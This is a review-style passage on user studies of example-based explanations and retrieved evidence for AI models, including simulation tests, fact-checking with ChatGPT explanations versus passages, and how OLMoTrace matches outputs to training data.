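In a simulation test, people see explanations of a model's outputs and then predict what the model will do with other inputs. They score a point for matching the model's output, even when it is wrong. Someone who understands why a classifier labelled one film review positive should be better at predicting the label it gives another.

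Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of this test with 32 trained undergraduates, who completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. In the forward version, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual version, students saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered copy of the input. They predicted the model's output for the copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not do well by giving the correct label.

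One set of inputs consisted of film-review excerpts, and the other was a table of personal data from which a network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Of the five kinds of explanation, the closest to retrieval came from a prototype model. For reviews it had 40 learned prototypes per label, and it scored each label $c$ by the closest of that label's prototypes, $P_c$:

$$f(x)_c=\max_{p\in P_c}\exp\left(-\|g(x)-p\|^2\right)$$

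Here $g(x)$ is the network's vector for the input. Students saw the closest prototype, shown as a review excerpt, and up to six words that contributed most to the match.

| Tests | Average accuracy before explanations (%) | Change with prototypes (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both versions | 62.7 | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 0.42 |
| Income, both versions | 70.7 | +1.7 | −8.4 to +11.8 | 0.71 |
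| Forward, both kinds of data | 69.7 | −2.6 | −12.2 to +7.0 | 0.57 |
| Counterfactual, both kinds of data | 63.1 | +9.5 | +1.0 to +18.1 | 0.03 |

On text alone, prototypes had no detectable effect. They had a detectable effect only in the counterfactual tests, when text and income data were pooled. The only other detectable effect in the study came from LIME's feature scores, which raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains.

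One failure shows why a prototype can be hard to use. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered copy, "bittersweet" became "teary" and the film was "vibrant with devoid events", and the model labelled it negative. The closest prototype was a review that praised a first-time director's control of his screenplay, and none of its words were highlighted. The prototype had determined the original label, but students had no way to see what the two reviews had in common. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after students saw the explanations.

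Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. High ratings can even be a warning sign, since *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who found a language model's reasoning trace helpful tended to believe its answer was correct.

### Similar pictures and similar passages

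Nearest neighbours have a better record with photographs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and some also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph. For everyday objects and animals, people who saw the neighbours judged the label correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence. When the classifier mistook one bird for another, the neighbours' plumage was often visibly different from that of the bird in the photograph.

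On dog breeds, the neighbours lowered people's accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. The drop seems to come mainly from photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, since neighbours did help with unaltered ones. For the altered photographs, the search often returned photographs of a breed almost identical to the right one, and people who were not dog experts accepted the wrong label.

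Text examples are probably even harder to use than images. A viewer can take in four photographs at a glance, but a reader has to read two long passages, remember both and decide which of their many shared features matters. The students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study had this difficulty, and rarely found a planted pattern from whole training examples alone.

Readers also need to know enough to judge a passage. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, paired people with a computer in Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players interrupt a question as soon as they think they know the answer. The computer found the most relevant training document by word matching and gave that document's label as its answer, so the passage shown was the source of the answer. Experts could confidently overrule the computer when it was wrong. Novices answered more aggressively with its help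 but were worse at telling good help from bad. Players saw different combinations of passages, scores and highlighted words, so this difference can't be attributed to the passages alone.

Showing how the model did on the retrieved examples may help. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples were better than feature-based explanations at helping people decide when to rely on an AI system. They were an especially strong warning against relying on the system when it had misjudged both of the examples shown.

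### Checking claims against retrieved passages

Retrieved passages can help a reader check an answer without explaining the model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether difficult claims were true. Each worker judged 20 claims under one of five conditions. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw explanations written by gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of the time, which had read the same passages.

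Accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the explanation took about 1.0 minute per claim, and reading the passages took 2.5 minutes. But the two kinds of help had very different effects when ChatGPT was wrong.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61 | 49 |
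| Retrieved passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

On its own, ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so workers who read its explanations did slightly worse than they would have by always accepting its verdict.

The workers who saw only passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, which may largely explain why the passages misled them less. Workers who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages, but they were right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that adding passages significantly reduced over-reliance, but the difference between 43% and 35% was not significant in their own test (p = 0.15). With 16 workers per condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

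*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a larger experiment with newer answers, found some benefit from sources. In it, 308 people answered factual questions after seeing responses collected from GPT-4o in summer 2024. Half of the responses were wrong by design.

| Response contained | Agreed when it was right (%) | Agreed when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
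| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| All three | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Explanations made people agree with an answer more often whether or not it was right, while sources helped them separate right answers from wrong ones. The sources played no part in producing the answers; the researchers took them from Perplexity, a search service, and attached them afterwards. An unfaithful citation can therefore help someone judge whether a claim is true, though it does not show why the model made the claim.

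However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model's answer was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Part of this difference may be because careful people open more links. The sources in this study were also real and mostly accurate, and sources elsewhere may not be.

Sources also affect how much people trust an answer, but that trust does not always match the answer's quality. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of RAG responses, source attribution raised trust more than anything else for factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored it for subjective ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier work in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer poorly. Making evidence easier to inspect may not change what people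 do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims to evidence in scholarly papers. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not differ significantly.

### How OLMoTrace finds exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in the Allen Institute for AI's public Playground, a website where people chat with the institute's OLMo models. The tool highlights parts of a response that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. This is possible only because the institute has access to all of the training data.

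The tool sorts the training data in advance, because reading through trillions of tokens for every response would take far too long. It takes the text starting at each position in the data and puts all these texts in dictionary order. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the response, it finds where the response from that word onward would appear in the sorted list. The training text that shares the longest opening with it must be next to that place. Each starting point therefore needs only one lookup, and the work for a response of $L$ tokens and training data of $N$ tokens grows in proportion to $L\log N$.

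The tool discards matches that lie inside longer ones and those that run past the end of a sentence. It then ranks the rest by multiplying together how common each token is in the training data:

$$\text{score}(s)=\prod_{t\in s}p(t)$$

A low score means the phrase is long, unusual or both. Three tokens with frequencies of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 score $10^{-9}$, while five tokens with a frequency of 0.05 each score about $3\times10^{-7}$, so the shorter but rarer phrase ranks higher. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring phrases, one for every 20 tokens of the response, and fetches up to ten documents for each, picking ten occurrences at random if there are more. It then orders the documents by BM25, with the user's prompt and the whole response as the query. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

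Liu and colleagues tested whether the top documents were relevant, using 98 conversations and a scale from 0 to 3. One human expert's scores averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. GPT-4o's scores for the same documents averaged 1.73 and 1.28, and had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. The researchers then adjusted the tool to raise GPT-4o's scores, which reached 1.82 and 1.50, with 63% of the first documents rated relevant. No person rated the final version, so some of the improvement may reflect how GPT-4o scores documents.

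The scale also measures only whether a document is on the right topic. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a document about one of those symptoms gets the top score even if it doesn't support what the model wrote.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output, supporting evidence or a citation. They say it is reasonable to guess that documents with the same wording influenced the output, but they did not test this. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem, and the line that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears verbatim in the training data, but a model that had worked out the line for itself would have written the same thing.

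The location of a match can mislead in a similar way. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. These percentages are weak evidence of where the decision came from, because a decision of a few words has little text to match and the tool favours long phrases.

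### Exact wording and vector distance

An exact text match is easier to understand than a vector match, because the reader sees the shared words highlighted and knows they are why the document came up. The vector search in Steerling-8B returns a training passage without showing what made it close. An exact search can also establish that a phrase does not occur in the training data, which a vector search can't do because it may have missed a better match.

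Exact matching misses anything the model has reworded. If the training data state that the Space Needle opened for the 1962 World's Fair and the model writes that Seattle's tower dates from that exhibition, the two share almost no wording, though a good vector search might connect them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this problem in code by renaming variables and functions, then searching for the source. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, but above 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. The new names had broken the code into short fragments that many other programs also contained.

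### Few user studies of training examples

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether training examples help people understand a language model's outputs. Liu and colleagues measured OLMoTrace's speed and the relevance of the documents it retrieves, but not what its users learned. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) selects small sets of training examples as explanations and scores them with an automatic measure. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) showed people the three nearest training cases, but these were loan applications, which a reader can compare one column at a time.

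Examples of text may still contain information that people could use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment on detecting deceptive text to estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could have gained from the explanations. Both examples and heatmaps had substantial potential value, though real readers may gain much less.

Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test could be adapted to measure how much retrieved examples help people understand a model. One group would see a model's answer with its nearest training examples, another would see the answer with random examples on the same topic, and both would predict how the model answers an altered question. The random examples serve as a control because any text on the topic might help people guess, even if it was unrelated to the model's answer.
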